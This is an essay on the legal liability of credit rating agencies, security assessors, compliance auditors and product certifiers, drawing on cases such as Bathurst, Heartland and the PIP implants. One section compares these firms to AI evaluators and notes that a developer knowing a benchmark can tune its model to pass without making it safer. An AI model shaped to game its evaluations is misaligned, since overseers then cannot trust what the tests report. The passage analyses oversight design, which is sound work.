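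Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's report on a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). Only six private-sector American companies had that grade in early 2010. The commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded, and it called the three big agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

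A bond can be downgraded without losing money, however. The NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises research by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who tracked mortgage securities issued without government backing through the end of 2013. Total losses were about 6.5% of the securities' pre-crisis value, and subprime AAA bonds did comparatively well. Losses on all the AAA bonds averaged 2.3%, which is modest for a housing crash, though a lot for bonds that buyers had treated as almost risk-free. The number of downgrades therefore can't show how many of the original ratings were careless.

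### Four defences against investors

The best-known defence relies on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Agencies described themselves as part of the financial press and their ratings as "the world's shortest editorials". *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) explains that if a court accepts that a rating is speech on a matter of public concern, the claimant may have to prove more than carelessness. The standard is "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some courts went further. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the software company Compuware against Moody's, which had rated it, partly because the court considered a rating to be a prediction based on judgment about many factors, which could not be proved false.

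Other courts looked at how the agency had behaved. A newspaper chooses its subjects for their news value, but an agency usually rates a mortgage bond because the issuer has paid it to. In a 2003 case about Fitch, the third of the big agencies, a federal appeals court noted that Fitch had also helped plan the deal, which reporters do not normally do with the events they cover. De Bruyne finds that courts have also given less protection to ratings prepared for a select group of investors than to those published for everyone.

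The agencies also printed disclaimers saying that a rating was not a recommendation to buy and that nobody should rely on it as advice. Their third defence was that they had no contract with investors. New York courts, following *Ultramares*, required a relationship close to a contract before an investor could sue over a careless statement. Some investors met this requirement by showing that the agency had prepared the rating specifically to persuade a small, qualified group to buy. Others failed because they had never dealt with the agency directly.

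The fourth defence was a regulation, Rule 436(g) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that offers securities to the American public must file a registration statement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, accountants, engineers and other experts who agree to be named in it are liable for errors in their part unless they can prove that they took reasonable care. From 1982, the rule exempted officially recognised rating agencies from this liability, even when a rating appeared in the same document as an auditor's opinion and helped to sell the same bond.

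### The Rembrandt notes

A group of local councils in New South Wales brought the case that tested these arguments most fully. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO. The trial judge, Jagot (2012), agreed with a witness who called it "grotesquely complicated" (*Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*). Investors in a CPDO in effect sold insurance against default by the companies in two market indices. They earned premiums, but lost money whenever the market price of such insurance rose.

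The CPDO could insure up to 15 times what the investors had put in. If the price of a five-year contract rises by one percentage point, the seller loses roughly 4–5% of the amount insured, which at 15 times leverage is 60–75% of the investment. The CPDO also increased its bets after losses, up to the limit, and ABN Amro compared this to a gambler doubling his stake. Either the bets paid off within ten years, or the notes lost about 90% of their value and the arrangement ended.

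Standard & Poor's (S&P) estimated the risk of default by simulating the next ten years, generally 100,000 times. To earn AAA, the CPDO had to default in fewer than 0.728% of the simulations. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would build its model, so it worked out in advance which inputs would produce a AAA rating and pressed S&P to adopt them. At least one person at S&P thought the bank had effectively "gamed" the model.

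The most important input was volatility, or how sharply the price of insurance moved. S&P had assumed 35% for an earlier product based on the same indices. ABN Amro told S&P in writing five times that the actual average was 15%. The true figure was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated but never did. Several other assumptions were also generous. The table compares them with the evidence available when S&P rated Rembrandt 2006-3, the notes that the councils bought.

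| Input | Evidence | S&P's assumption | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | About 28% | 15% | No AAA, even at 25% |
| Current price of insurance, per year | 0.294% of the amount insured | 0.36% | No AAA |
| How long prices would stay low | They had been around 0.4% or less for some time | One year at 0.4%, then nine at 0.8% | No AAA if they stayed at 0.4% for two years |
| Cost when insured companies lose their own good ratings | Other agencies allowed for it | Left out | Could cancel an assumed gain that the rating depended on |

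By October 2006 S&P had decided that 15% was too low and it should use 25%. It still treated Rembrandt 2006-3 as a copy of an earlier issue, ran no new simulations and assigned AAA on 31 October. The senior analyst involved in rating CPDOs wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model". When potential investors asked whether S&P had considered the cost in the table's last row, ABN Amro decided not to pass the question on because it feared opening "a can of worms" and delaying its sales.

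Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that councils had long trusted with their deposits, bought the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils that later sued. The price of insurance rose in the financial crisis and stayed high, and in October 2008 the notes collapsed. The councils got back less than a tenth of their money.

### Why the disclaimers failed

Justice Jagot ruled for the councils in 2012, and three appeal judges largely upheld her decision in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes it as probably the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

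The judges accepted that a rating is an opinion. But an expert who gives an opinion also implies that she has reasonable grounds for it and took reasonable care in forming it, and a court can check both. S&P had to do what a competent agency would do, including calculating the volatility itself, but it did not have to predict the future correctly. By the time of the appeal, S&P conceded that the rating was flawed and argued mainly that it owed the investors no duty of care.

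S&P's disclaimers failed because they did not address the councils' complaint, which was about careless work, as Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains. S&P's letters stated that the rating was not investment advice, and the judges agreed that it wasn't. A disclaimer telling investors not to use the rating at all would have contradicted the rating's purpose, since ABN Amro had paid for it so that investors would use it. The trial judge thought that reading the disclaimers as excluding any duty of care would make ratings futile, and that an agency wanting such an exclusion would at least have to display it far more prominently.

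S&P also raised the concern behind *Ultramares*, that it would be liable to an indeterminate number of people. It did not know the councils' names, but it knew that they belonged to a definite class, the investors in these notes, and that they could lose what they paid. The issue was worth A$40 million, with a minimum purchase of A$500,000, and S&P could set conditions on the use of its rating or withdraw it. The lack of a contract with the councils did not protect S&P from liability either. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the judges stressed that S&P's rating was the only available information on the notes' creditworthiness and that no council could check it.

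That reasoning also limits when a rating agency owes a duty. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* points out that a duty would be much harder to establish if the product were simple, or if the investor could assess the risk or afford an adviser to do it.

### Thirds, or the whole loss from any one of them

S&P gave the rating, ABN Amro built the product and misinformed S&P, and LGFS recommended the notes to the councils without properly explaining the risks or disclosing its conflict of interest. At trial, Justice Jagot held each firm liable for a third of the councils' loss. S&P and ABN Amro also had to split the loss on the notes that LGFS had kept. She refused to reduce any buyer's damages for a lack of care.

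The appeal court held each firm liable to the councils for the full amount of the damages, not just a third. Australian legislation allows a court to apportion damages for misleading conduct in general, but the firms had also breached section 1041E of the Corporations Act, which covers materially false statements that induce people to buy financial products. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that the judges held that damages under that section cannot be apportioned. The High Court adopted the same reading in another case in 2015. The split into thirds remained for negligence alone.

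Suppose a council lost A$900,000 and LGFS had gone bankrupt. Under the trial judge's division, the council could collect A$300,000 each from S&P and ABN Amro and would lose the rest. After the appeal, it could collect all A$900,000 from S&P, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the victim or the other wrongdoers bear the risk that one wrongdoer cannot pay. Under the appeal court's rule, a defendant also gains less by arguing that someone else in the chain was more to blame. In the actual case, LGFS was insured, and the trial judge ordered the insurer to cover LGFS's liability to the councils.

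### American rulings and the government settlements

American investors won useful rulings, but mostly early in their cases. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), investors had bought highly rated notes from a company that borrowed short-term to buy longer-term assets, including mortgage securities. They alleged that the rating agencies' fees depended on the deal closing with the desired ratings. A federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment did not protect ratings distributed to a select group, and that a standard disclaimer could not excuse a rating the agency did not genuinely or reasonably believe. The parties settled in 2013, shortly before trial.

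CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, sued over $1.3 billion it had invested in three similar companies. In *CalPERS v. Moody's* (2014), a state appeals court let its claim for negligent misrepresentation continue. The court treated the ratings as statements about the companies' present financial health, not just predictions. It also ruled that an investor could justifiably rely on a rating despite a broad disclaimer, especially where the public lacked the information to judge for itself. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's settled for $130 million in 2016.

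These rulings follow much the same reasoning as *Bathurst*, but they established only that the investors had a case worth trying. The Australian judge heard experts, read the internal emails and made findings about what S&P had done. The American cases settled before any court made comparable findings.

Governments recovered larger sums. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had defrauded investors by presenting its ratings as independent and objective while adjusting them to please issuers. S&P argued that its claims of independence were "puffery", promotional language that no reasonable investor would take literally. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that basis. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it had broken the law. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar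 claims for about $864 million, also without admitting liability. The puffery argument is hard to reconcile with the First Amendment defence, because the agency seeks the protection due to an honest opinion while arguing that nobody should have believed it was independent.

Most of the money went to public treasuries, and the settlements set no precedent on whether a rating agency owes ordinary investors a duty of care. They did show that a government that could demand documents and seek penalties could get past defences that had stopped many private claimants.

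### Congress removes an exemption and the market stops

The attempt to change the law for investors began in October 2009, when the SEC asked for comments on abolishing Rule 436(g). *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), from the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General, reports that five of the eleven letters the SEC published came from the agencies' own staff and consultants, who opposed the idea. Congress then ended the legal force of the rule through Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform law signed on 21 July 2010, with effect from the following day. The Act also described the agencies' work as "fundamentally commercial in character" and said it should carry the same liability as auditors' work.

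For the repeal to work, the agencies had to cooperate. Under Regulation AB, an issuer whose sale of asset-backed securities depended on a rating had to disclose the rating in the registration statement. With Rule 436(g) gone, the issuer also needed the agency's written consent to be named as an expert. In the week before the repeal took effect, the major agencies announced that they would not give it. Issuers could not sell most of these securities without a rating, so without the agencies' consent they could not register them.

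On 22 July 2010 the public market for new asset-backed securities stopped. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reported that Ford's finance company had already pulled a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans. Also on 22 July, SEC staff wrote to Ford that they would not recommend enforcement against issuers who left the rating out, and Ford's sale went ahead. The relief was meant to last six months, but in November the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended it "pending further notice" because the agencies still refused. A House committee voted in 2011 to restore the exemption, but Congress did not pass the bill.

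Investors could still see the ratings. Fitch published a report on the Ford deal, and issuers could put ratings in separate sales documents. But the ratings no longer appeared in the registration statement, the one document in which a careless expert faces section 11 liability.

On one reading, the agencies were right about the danger of expert liability. Moody's had warned that it would rate fewer borrowers, especially smaller ones, if it faced such liability. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, lawyers consulting for Moody's, emphasised that the agency would have to prove it had taken care, while investors would not have to prove fault. A default will occasionally follow even a sound AAA rating, and juries may find it hard to judge a forecast without hindsight. The SEC staff added that investors might lose the other protections of registration if issuers moved their deals elsewhere.

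Martha Coakley, the Massachusetts attorney general, thought the SEC had let the agencies defeat the reform when it could have waited for them to price the new risk or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. She noted that businesses had also predicted in the 1930s that section 11 would stifle finance, yet no plaintiff recovered substantial damages under it for 30 years. Agencies without official recognition had never had the exemption.

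The events of July 2010 support Coakley's reading somewhat better, though they don't settle it. If an agency thought it had a 1-in-10,000 chance of having to repay the whole $1.08 billion of Ford's deal, the expected cost would be $108,000, which it could probably add to its fee. At 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $10.8 million, and the agency might sensibly refuse. Nobody learned which estimate was closer, because the relief arrived before any agency had to set a fee for the risk. The episode does show that Congress had made liability depend on the consent of the firms it wanted to hold liable, while another rule made their ratings indispensable.

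Section 933(b) of the Act, which did not depend on anyone's consent, made it easier to begin a securities fraud case against an agency. An investor may now point to facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its method relied on, or to have an independent source verify them. S&P's failure to check the 15% figure is close to what this provision describes, although an American investor would still have to show recklessness, whereas the Australian councils had to show only carelessness.

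### Article 35a in the European Union

In 2013 the EU added article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies, allowing investors to claim directly against an agency without having a contract with it. The agency must have committed one of the infringements listed in the regulation, intentionally or with gross negligence, and the infringement must have affected the rating. The investor must also prove that they reasonably relied on the rating when deciding to buy, keep or sell the rated investment. An agency can limit this liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law permits it, so a blanket disclaimer is a poor defence.

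De Bruyne considers the burden of proof high. National courts also decide what "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied" mean, so the same rating could lead to liability in one member state and not in another. If the councils had been European, the 15% error might well have counted as gross negligence, but they would also have had to match it to an item on the list. National law still governs claims for ordinary negligence.

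### How far an AI evaluation resembles a rating

ABN Amro's work on S&P's model has a counterpart in AI. A developer that knows a benchmark's questions or scoring can adjust its model until it passes, without making it any safer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also worry that developers will shop for favourable auditors, and want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. At the lower of their four assurance levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. *Bathurst* suggests that this reliance is risky for the auditor when a figure the company supplies is important and easy to check, because S&P remained liable even though its client had misinformed it.

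The opinion defence would fit some AI evaluations better than others. An auditor who concludes that a developer's safeguards are adequate is giving an expert opinion, and probably implies, as S&P did, that she has reasonable grounds. A benchmark score is closer to a measurement, and a dispute over it would more likely be about what it implies. In the United States, how the result circulates could matter even more. A report prepared for a few named buyers resembles the ratings in *Abu Dhabi*. A free public leaderboard looks more like something the press would publish, so the evaluations with the largest audiences may be the hardest to sue over.

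Default is also a defined event, and S&P had a numerical threshold for how often it could happen, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed definition or threshold for "unsafe". Because the number of notes was limited, S&P knew roughly who might lose money and how much. An AI model may serve millions of people in ways its evaluator never considered, with no natural limit on the harm. A court that accepted all the reasoning in *Bathurst* could still decide that an AI evaluator's potential liability was too indeterminate, at least for financial losses.

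Another difference is that developers often alter a model or the software around it, whereas a bond's terms stay fixed and the agency can downgrade it when conditions change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Someone harmed by an AI system would have to show that the evaluator was careless in assessing the version that caused the harm, or had promised to keep monitoring the system.

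Most buyers of AI are free to ignore a benchmark score, so AI evaluators generally lack the power that the rating agencies had in July 2010. A law that required an evaluation before an AI system could be sold might give them that power, particularly if only a few firms were qualified and each could refuse to be named. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice, designed to leave no gap in liability. Legislators would have to settle the terms of that protection before making evaluation compulsory, because afterwards the evaluators could stop the market by refusing to be named.

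## Security scanners, payment-card assessors and the breaches they did not prevent

Organisations that hold sensitive data check their computer systems for weaknesses, using their own staff or an outside firm. In the 2000s the payment-card networks made outside checks compulsory for many businesses. The firms approved for this work accepted it and used their contracts to limit their liability for mistakes, whereas the rating agencies refused to be named in 2010. After several large breaches, banks, insurers and clients tried to make the approved firms pay more.

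### Why the Equifax scan found nothing

In 2017 attackers stole personal information about 148 million Americans from Equifax, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies. They used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. According to TechTarget's timeline, the flaw became public on 7 March, the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax on 8 March, and a day later Equifax told the responsible staff to patch their systems. Attackers began exploiting the flaw on 10 March. On 15 March Equifax ran its own scan for systems that still had the flaw and found none. The scan missed the Automated Consumer Interview System, a custom-built website where people disputed entries in their credit files.

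A vulnerability scanner sends test requests to a list of addresses and looks for replies that reveal a known flaw. It cannot detect flaws at addresses missing from the list. Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, and the Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had not set up the scanner to search every website that might be vulnerable. Staff who read the result could not tell from it whether the network was free of the flaw or the scanner had missed part of the network.

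Other safeguards failed too. Equifax trusted its administrators to install patches and did not check that they had. Equipment meant to inspect the website's traffic had not done so for 19 months because nobody had renewed a security certificate. Attackers also found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them reach further into the network. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee investigated for 14 months. The first finding in the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) is that the breach was "entirely preventable".

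Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress in October 2017 that an individual had failed to pass on the instruction to patch, and that the scanner had then missed the flaw. The company had just dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior technology executive. According to Nextgov's *'Culture of cybersecurity complacency' blamed for 2017 Equifax hack* (2018), Payne had received the alert and not told others. But more than 400 other people had also received it, and Payne told the committee's staff that forwarding such messages was not his job. A warning sent to hundreds of people, none of them named as responsible for acting on it, is easily left to somebody else, so Payne's failure to forward the alert was at most a small part of what went wrong.

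In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle claims by federal agencies and the states. The minimum included $300 million for consumers, $175 million for the states and $100 million in penalties. Equifax had done its own scanning, so it had no outside checker to share the cost.

A clean scan means a tool found none of the flaws it can recognise, at the addresses it tried, on the day it ran. Anyone relying on the result needs to know all three limits, but a one-line summary usually leaves them out. AI safety tests have similar limits.

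### How the card networks require an assessment

When a shopper pays by card, the merchant sends the details to a processor, which works with a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the bank that issued the card. Since 2006 a council founded by the major networks has maintained the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a common set of rules for protecting card details. The networks impose it on their member banks, which impose it by contract on processors and merchants.

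The council approves two kinds of checker. A scanning vendor uses an automated tool to probe a company's systems at least once a quarter. An assessor visits the largest merchants and processors every year, interviews staff, reads policies and issues a report on compliance. A large processor can't stay in business without a passing report. The company being checked chooses and pays the checker, as bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies.

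After a breach, the card networks calculate the cost of fraud and replacement cards and pass it back through a chain of contracts. Manatt's *Cincinnati Court Rules Against Merchant Services Company Over Data Breach Fines* describes the case of Spec's, a Texas liquor store chain where malware exposed more than 550,000 cards. Visa and Mastercard charged Citigroup, which charged First Data, the processor. First Data tried to recover the money from Spec's, but a federal appeals court held that their contract excluded such indirect losses, so First Data had to absorb them.

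The assessor is not part of this chain of payments because its only contract is with its client. Anyone else who wants it to contribute has to sue.

### Two suits by banks that had not hired the assessor

Merrick Bank's suit against Savvis was one of the first against a data security auditor. Hunton's *Liability for Data Security Auditors* recounts that Merrick offered to work with a processor, CardSystems, if it obtained certification under Visa's security programme, which preceded PCI DSS. In 2004 Savvis audited CardSystems and found that it had "implemented sufficient security solutions". Visa certified the company shortly afterwards. Within a year hackers had broken in and exposed as many as 40 million card accounts.

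According to the federal court's account in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*, investigators later found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years, including on the day Savvis passed it. Encryption was one of the requirements Savvis was supposed to check, so this was a much simpler failure than missing an unknown flaw.

Merrick said it had paid about $16 million to the card networks because of the breach. It sued Savvis for negligence and negligent misrepresentation, relying on the certification rather than on any promise Savvis had made to it. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) described the case as one that could change who bears liability in the card industry. Merrick had a better answer to *Ultramares* than most outsiders because the programme existed to help banks decide which processors to trust.

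Savvis argued that Merrick had sued too late. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis Update* (2009) explains that the time limit was two years and that Merrick had sued CardSystems in January 2006. Savvis said that a bank that knew enough to sue the processor should have realised it might also have a claim against the assessor. In early 2010 the court refused to dismiss the case, and American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances* reported that both claims would continue. No court appears to have ruled afterwards on whether Savvis was careless.

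In late 2013 hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target, which had passed its PCI DSS assessment that September. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both Target and the security company Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network, reported no vulnerabilities and failed to notice the intrusion while monitoring the network. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. Both banks withdrew within about a week, before any court had ruled, but kept the right to sue again.

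The withdrawal left open whether a scanning vendor owes anything to the banks that issue cards. But it shows how little outsiders may know about what an assessor agreed to do, since the banks had no access to Target's contracts and could easily have misunderstood them.

### Heartland's insurers and the three contracts

Trustwave also checked Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor. Heartland kept its payment network separate from the corporate network that staff used for email and everyday work. Only systems connected to card data had to be scanned, so Trustwave's scans in August and September 2007 left out Payroll Manager, a corporate-network application that had been vulnerable since July.

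In December a hacker used that weakness to plant malware. Heartland noticed within two days but failed to remove all of it. Trustwave issued a report in April 2008 finding Heartland compliant. The two networks turned out to have at least three connections, and by 14 May the malware had reached the payment network. The thieves took more than 88 million card numbers.

According to the Superior Court of Delaware's *Trustwave Holdings v. Beazley Ins. Co* (2019), Heartland's losses exceeded $148 million, including settlements of $60 million with Visa and $41.4 million with Mastercard. Two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, had reimbursed Heartland $30 million by the end of 2010, which gave them its right to recover that sum from others. They did not demand it from Trustwave until February 2018. The court dismissed their claims for negligence and breach of contract as too late, but let them proceed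 with a claim on an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. The insurers had to show which of three contracts applied.

| Contract | Main purpose | Indemnity for a failure to do the work properly | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Compliance checks | None | Not in dispute |
| 2005 | Commission for referring customers to Trustwave | Yes | A limit on indirect losses, which Trustwave never invoked |
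| 2007 | Compliance checks | Yes | Gross negligence only, and no more than the fees paid |

Both sides agreed that the 2007 contract covered the April 2008 report. The insurers argued that the 2005 referral agreement covered the earlier scans, mainly because the scan reports named software mentioned in that agreement. In its second ruling, the Superior Court of Delaware (2024) thought this evidence thin but sufficient for a trial. If the 2004 contract covered the scans, the insurers could recover nothing for them.

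For the 2008 report, the indemnity and the cap contradicted each other. In one clause Trustwave promised to cover "any costs" from certain claims, and another limited its liability to its fees without making an exception for indemnities. The judge left the parties' intent to be decided at trial, but held that the cap would be enforceable if it applied. The insurers put Heartland's fees at about $80,000, so under the cap they would recover less than 0.3% of their $30 million. Delaware courts had upheld similar caps for home inspectors and fire-alarm companies, reasoning that a firm liable for its clients' whole losses would have to charge like an insurer.

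Trustwave also pointed to a clause stating that its services did not guarantee that Heartland's systems were secure. The judge refused to treat the clause as a complete defence, because Trustwave had promised to work "in a professional and workmanlike manner". S&P's disclaimers had failed for a similar reason in the *Bathurst* case. But a liability cap, unlike a disclaimer, can protect a checker even after someone proves that its work was careless.

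The parties also disagreed about who should have included Payroll Manager in the scans. The card industry's scanning procedures gave Heartland "ultimate responsibility" for the scope and held it responsible for any breach through something left out. The insurers' expert thought Trustwave should have found the connections itself. There was no direct proof that the connections existed at the time of the scans, and a Trustwave employee testified that a scan might have missed the flaw anyway. The case over the 2008 report looked stronger, because worksheets attached to it mentioned remote access to the payment network. But Heartland had told Trustwave only that it had found a weakness in December, not that somebody had used it.

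Trustwave argued that Heartland's own poor clean-up caused the loss. The judge was unconvinced, partly because Heartland needed an approved firm's certification to stay in business and so was unlikely to ignore that firm's instructions. If the law required AI developers to obtain an evaluator's approval, the same reasoning could make it harder for the evaluator to argue that the developer would not have listened.

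The 2024 ruling sent all these questions to trial. No verdict or settlement appears to be public, nearly 18 years after Heartland discovered the theft.

### When the client itself sues

A client has a contract to rely on, so it avoids the biggest obstacle Merrick faced. In October 2013 the casino company Affinity Gaming hired Trustwave to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Trustwave told Affinity that the breach was contained. Affinity later hired another security firm, Mandiant, and alleged that Mandiant had found intruders active both before and after Trustwave's assurance. According to SecurityWeek, Affinity accused Trustwave in its complaint of examining only a small part of Affinity's systems. Trustwave denied the allegations.

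In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's claims for breach of contract and fraud proceed, according to Stein Mitchell's *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*. She dismissed some of the negligence allegations, according to Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*. The fraud claims mattered because courts generally refuse to let a contract limit liability for a deliberate lie. As in Merrick's suit, the ruling addressed only whether the complaint was adequate, and no final judgment appears to have been published.

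Insurers of another processor, Euronet, also sued Trustwave. Euronet had lost about two million card numbers, partly because a software vendor had failed to switch on encryption. JD Supra reports that a Delaware court dismissed several claims based on implied promises and let others proceed to discovery. The available rulings show that a security assessor can be sued, but they do not establish what care a court would require, and none contains findings as detailed as those about S&P in *Bathurst*.

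### Compliant until the breach

Visa used its own procedure to decide how much Heartland owed under Visa's rules. Visa relied on a forensic investigation by Verizon Business and concluded that the weakness in Payroll Manager and the connections between the networks both violated PCI DSS. Heartland offered Trustwave's 2008 report as proof that it had complied, but Visa rejected this evidence because the forensic investigation had been more thorough.

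The card industry has often drawn this conclusion. In March 2009 Ellen Richey, a senior risk executive at Visa, said that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was compliant when the breach occurred. This is weak evidence for the standard, because she could have said it almost as easily if the standard did little good. Suppose a company must keep 200 safeguards in place, and each independently has a 99.5% chance of working on a given day. The chance that all 200 are working is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%. An investigation that missed nothing would therefore find a violation at about 63% of such companies, whether or not anyone had attacked them.

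To learn whether compliance prevents breaches, investigators would have to examine breached and unbreached companies equally closely. A violation also explains a loss only if it helped the attacker. At Heartland it plausibly did, since the intruder crossed between networks that were supposed to be separate.

Visa offered protection from its fines to businesses that a forensic investigation found fully compliant at the time of a breach. A merchant could therefore pay for and pass an assessment every year, yet lose the protection if investigators found a lapse. Visa calculated that Heartland, which held a certificate, owed $138 million, and the two sides settled for $60 million. Heartland's assessor had already been paid, and the breach did not count against the standard.

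The industry replies that an assessment describes security on the day of the review. Visa warned on every page of its list of compliant companies that assessments are "only a 'snapshot'" of the controls in place. This defense is fair if someone opens a new connection the following week, because no annual visit can prevent that and the company is best placed to notice it.

The reply does not work for faults that already existed on the day of the assessment. CardSystems was already storing unencrypted data when Savvis approved it, and Payroll Manager had been vulnerable for nine months when Trustwave issued its report. Either the assessor missed the fault, the client hid it, or the agreed scope excluded it. Who is to blame depends on which of these happened, and a finding that the client "was not compliant" does not settle that.

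### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 raised the more basic possibility that some security reports were based on little real checking. Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies pass security audits. Its customers often want a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects customer data. The report is voluntary, but large businesses commonly ask for one before buying software.

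In March, an anonymous writer who said they worked for a Delve customer published a long accusation, along with leaked reports. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the platform supplied ready-made records of board meetings and security exercises that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. DeepDelver claimed that more than 99% of customers over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that these firms signed without independent checks.

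Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and alone issued the final reports, and that customers could choose an auditor from outside its network. It also described templates as normal in the industry. Its founders repeated this in a second statement, which called the accusations anonymous attacks. Accorp and Gradient do not appear to have answered publicly, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

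WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats a claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. That similarity would not be enough to prove the allegations, because companies using the same software might well receive similar descriptions of their controls. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should show who tested what, and when, but auditors do not keep them forever. Trustwave had discarded its papers for Heartland's 2008 report by the time the insurers demanded payment, and the judge declined to hold their disposal against Trustwave.

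The auditors have much to explain on either account. By Delve's account, they alone were responsible for the opinions they signed, and by DeepDelver's, they signed conclusions that Delve had written.

Some customers may share responsibility. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it lacked time to rewrite them. The company also had a public web page listing security measures it had never taken. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face legal exposure. WeMoral mentions a class action but gives few details.

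A hospital that bought software because of a SOC 2 report would be in much the same position as Merrick Bank. It could probably prove more easily than most outsiders that the auditor expected buyers to rely on the opinion, since companies commission these reports largely to show to customers.

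## Certification marks: the PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

A certification mark is a symbol showing that a product has met some standard. A company that receives a SOC 2 report can read it, but a consumer usually sees only the mark and cannot tell what the certifier examined. That difference underlies a long dispute over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of them with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group, certified PIP's quality system throughout the fraud. Women who received the implants have been suing TÜV Rheinland for more than a decade.

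### Eight announced visits

A manufacturer needs the CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. By applying it, the manufacturer declares that the device meets EU requirements. For a high-risk device, it must first satisfy a notified body, a private organisation designated by an EU state to assess products before sale. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. Gen Re, a reinsurance company, reports criticism that a manufacturer turned down by one body could keep trying others until one agreed. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some AI systems.

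PIP hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. Under the procedure PIP used, TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and checking implants, and whether staff followed them. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved a design file that named the filling as a gel from the American manufacturer Nusil. It renewed its approval of the quality system in 2007 and issued a new design certificate in May 2009, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court.

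The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV Rheinland never had an implant tested in those years. PIP had been using industrial gel since October 2002, and it used the advance notice to switch production to the approved gel and hide evidence of the industrial gel. In March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency found that many implants did not contain the approved gel. The industrial gel could cause inflammation and the implants might rupture early, so several countries' health authorities advised women to have them removed.

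TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. That describes the job fairly, but few patients could have known it, and even surgeons took the mark to mean more. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes a representative of Italian aesthetic doctors who said they were "tricked by a product that carried the CE label". The auditor in the hospital example also checked only procedures.

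### Why the women sued the certifier

About 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, according to estimates in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The French agency had counted more than 7,500 ruptures. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March 2010, two weeks after the inspection. Criminal courts convicted its managers of fraud, but the newspaper's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015) noted that the main culprits had little money.

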